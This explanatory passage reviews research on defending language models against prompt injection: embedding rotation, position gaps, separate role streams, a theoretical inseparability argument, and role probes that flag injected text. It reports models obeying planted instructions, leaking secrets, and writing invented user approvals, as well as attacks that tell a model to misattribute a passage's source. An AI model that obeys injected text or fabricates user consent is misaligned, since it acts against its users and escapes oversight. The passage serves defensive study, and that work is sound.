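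The difference may arise in later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could distinguish instructions from data perfectly at the start with either method. In later layers, its accuracy fell to about the level of a standard model with role embeddings but stayed higher with ASIDE. When Zverev and colleagues gave planted instructions the unrotated embeddings, the ASIDE model followed them almost twice as often, which shows that it uses the rotation to decide what to obey.

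Wang and colleagues instead changed the position numbers, leaving a gap between the system message and the user's message while keeping the order within each. With a gap of 500, for example, if the system message ended at position 100, the user's message would start at 601. Fine-tuning with such gaps helped models distinguish the two roles without making them worse on ordinary data.

ASIDE works only if the software can identify which text is data. An email program can treat the body of every email as data, but a chat window has no such rule for separating a log from a question in the same message. Zverev and colleagues left that case for later work. Attaching the log as a file would identify it as data. The experiments also covered only single exchanges, so they didn't test whether ASIDE prevents invented user turns.

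### One stream for each role

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single stream of tokens with one stream per role. The streams are like columns in a table, where each row is one step. At each step, the model reads a token from every input column and writes a token or a blank in every output column. It can attend to earlier rows in every column. A learned vector, like a role embedding, identifies each column, and positions in each column start at zero.

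To test security, Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B on ordinary instructions, once with separate streams for system, user and assistant and once with a single stream. On a benchmark of planted instructions, separate streams reduced the success rate of attacks from 76.0% to 42.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 80.7% to 41.9% for Qwen3-4B. In a game where attackers try to extract a secret, they still succeeded more than 95% of the time. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the models were small and had little training data.

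Separate streams could also help with invented user turns, because only the software fills the user's column. The model could still write "Human: yes, go ahead" in its own column, but there would be no reason for the harness to treat that as input. The version in the security tests would help less with pasted documents, because the document and the question would share the user's column. Su and colleagues sketch another version with a column for documents, but they tested neither version on ordinary pasted text. Edelman and colleagues say that the work on role embeddings, position gaps and streams didn't include attacks with imitation markers.

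### Is complete separation impossible?

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that training can never guarantee complete protection against prompt injection in a standard model. They define a model as secure if changing how untrusted text is encoded, without changing its meaning, never changes the model's decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or call a tool.

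They make three assumptions about the model. Trusted and untrusted text go through the same embeddings and attention, nothing unforgeable marks which is which, and the decisions come from this shared computation. They then argue in three steps. The first concerns how well anyone could recover the source of a text from the model's internal values:

lowest possible error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same values equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same value. At 0.9, even the best classifier would be wrong 5% of the time. Next, untrusted text must influence the decision, because a model that gave it no attention couldn't answer questions about it. Finally, training covers a finite number of examples, so it can't include all of the endless ways to encode the same request.

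The second assumption doesn't hold for a chat template with properly protected special tokens. Pant and colleagues treat role markers as strings that an attacker can type, but typing can't produce the protected tokens. Edelman and colleagues constructed a two-layer network that tracks roles correctly despite its shared embeddings, because later layers combine a token with the marker before it. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the values for trusted and untrusted text overlap in those layers.

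The proof's last step also doesn't support its conclusion that the model fails on some untested encoding. It shows only that good results on a finite set of examples don't guarantee good results on the rest. A model might generalise correctly even though nobody can prove it from the training data. When Pant and colleagues tried five kinds of injection on two small models, both models refused every harmful request, although the injections changed the wording of their replies.

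ASIDE is a useful test of the first assumption. Pant and colleagues write that it provides the separation they call for, and it does remove the shared embeddings. Text in the log cannot change its own rotation, so at the first layer TV should be 1 and the lowest possible error 0. This agrees with the perfect probe accuracy that Zverev and colleagues measured there.

But ASIDE doesn't meet the full requirement, which is a label that survives every layer and that attention can't alter. It applies the rotation only once, and attention then mixes instructions and data as usual. The log can still influence the decision, and the model still learns from a finite set of examples how to treat data. ASIDE makes a token's role easy to read but doesn't force the model to act on it, as the successful attacks against it show.

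Models can therefore track roles without separate embeddings, and adding these embeddings does not guarantee that a model will obey the right role. Pant and colleagues exclude some systems from their theorem, including those in which software outside the model authorises tool calls. For example, a harness might check for a real approval before a restart. A guarantee also matters less for ordinary pasted text. An attacker can search for a rare encoding that fools the model, but a server log is unlikely to contain one by accident.

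### Role probes as an alarm

The harness builds the context, so it has a record of every message's true role. If a passage came from a tool and a role probe classifies it as user text, the harness can raise an alarm before the agent acts. Most other errors are harder to detect this way because the harness has no correct answer to compare with the model's.

Edelman and colleagues trained such probes for Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B on artificial conversations full of random tokens. The probes needed no examples of attacks, yet did better than probes trained directly on attacks. For each model, they could detect more than 99% of attacks with no false alarms on 2,156 clean agent runs and conversations. Each attack had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts.

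Asking the model who sent a passage also worked until attacks included an instruction to attribute everything to a tool. It then caught none of the attacks on Gemma and 25% of those on Qwen. With a fixed threshold, the probes caught all of these attacks and flagged none of 1,000 clean conversations. Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic uses a related kind of probe to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

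Even with no false alarms in 2,156 cases, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.14%. Long documents could raise it, because the probe flags a message if any token exceeds the threshold. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a 60,000-token log would have a 5.8% chance of causing one.

Harmless transcripts are a harder case. If a tool fetches an old support chat, the model may represent the customer's lines as user text, which the probe would flag. A security team would consider this a false alarm, even though the probe had correctly detected role confusion. The published error rates don't show how often such flags would occur, because the clean cases were ordinary agent tasks. The probe also doesn't help when the employee pastes the log into the question, since the user label is then correct for the whole message.

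Copying and continuation need other checks. Software could detect copying by measuring the ten-token overlap between the reply and the pasted text, as Fang and colleagues did for reasoning traces. This check would probably miss a continued log, because invented lines with new timestamps share few long sequences with the original. A harness could flag replies that begin in the document's format, such as with a timestamp, but it would also flag a reply that opens with a legitimate quotation from the log.
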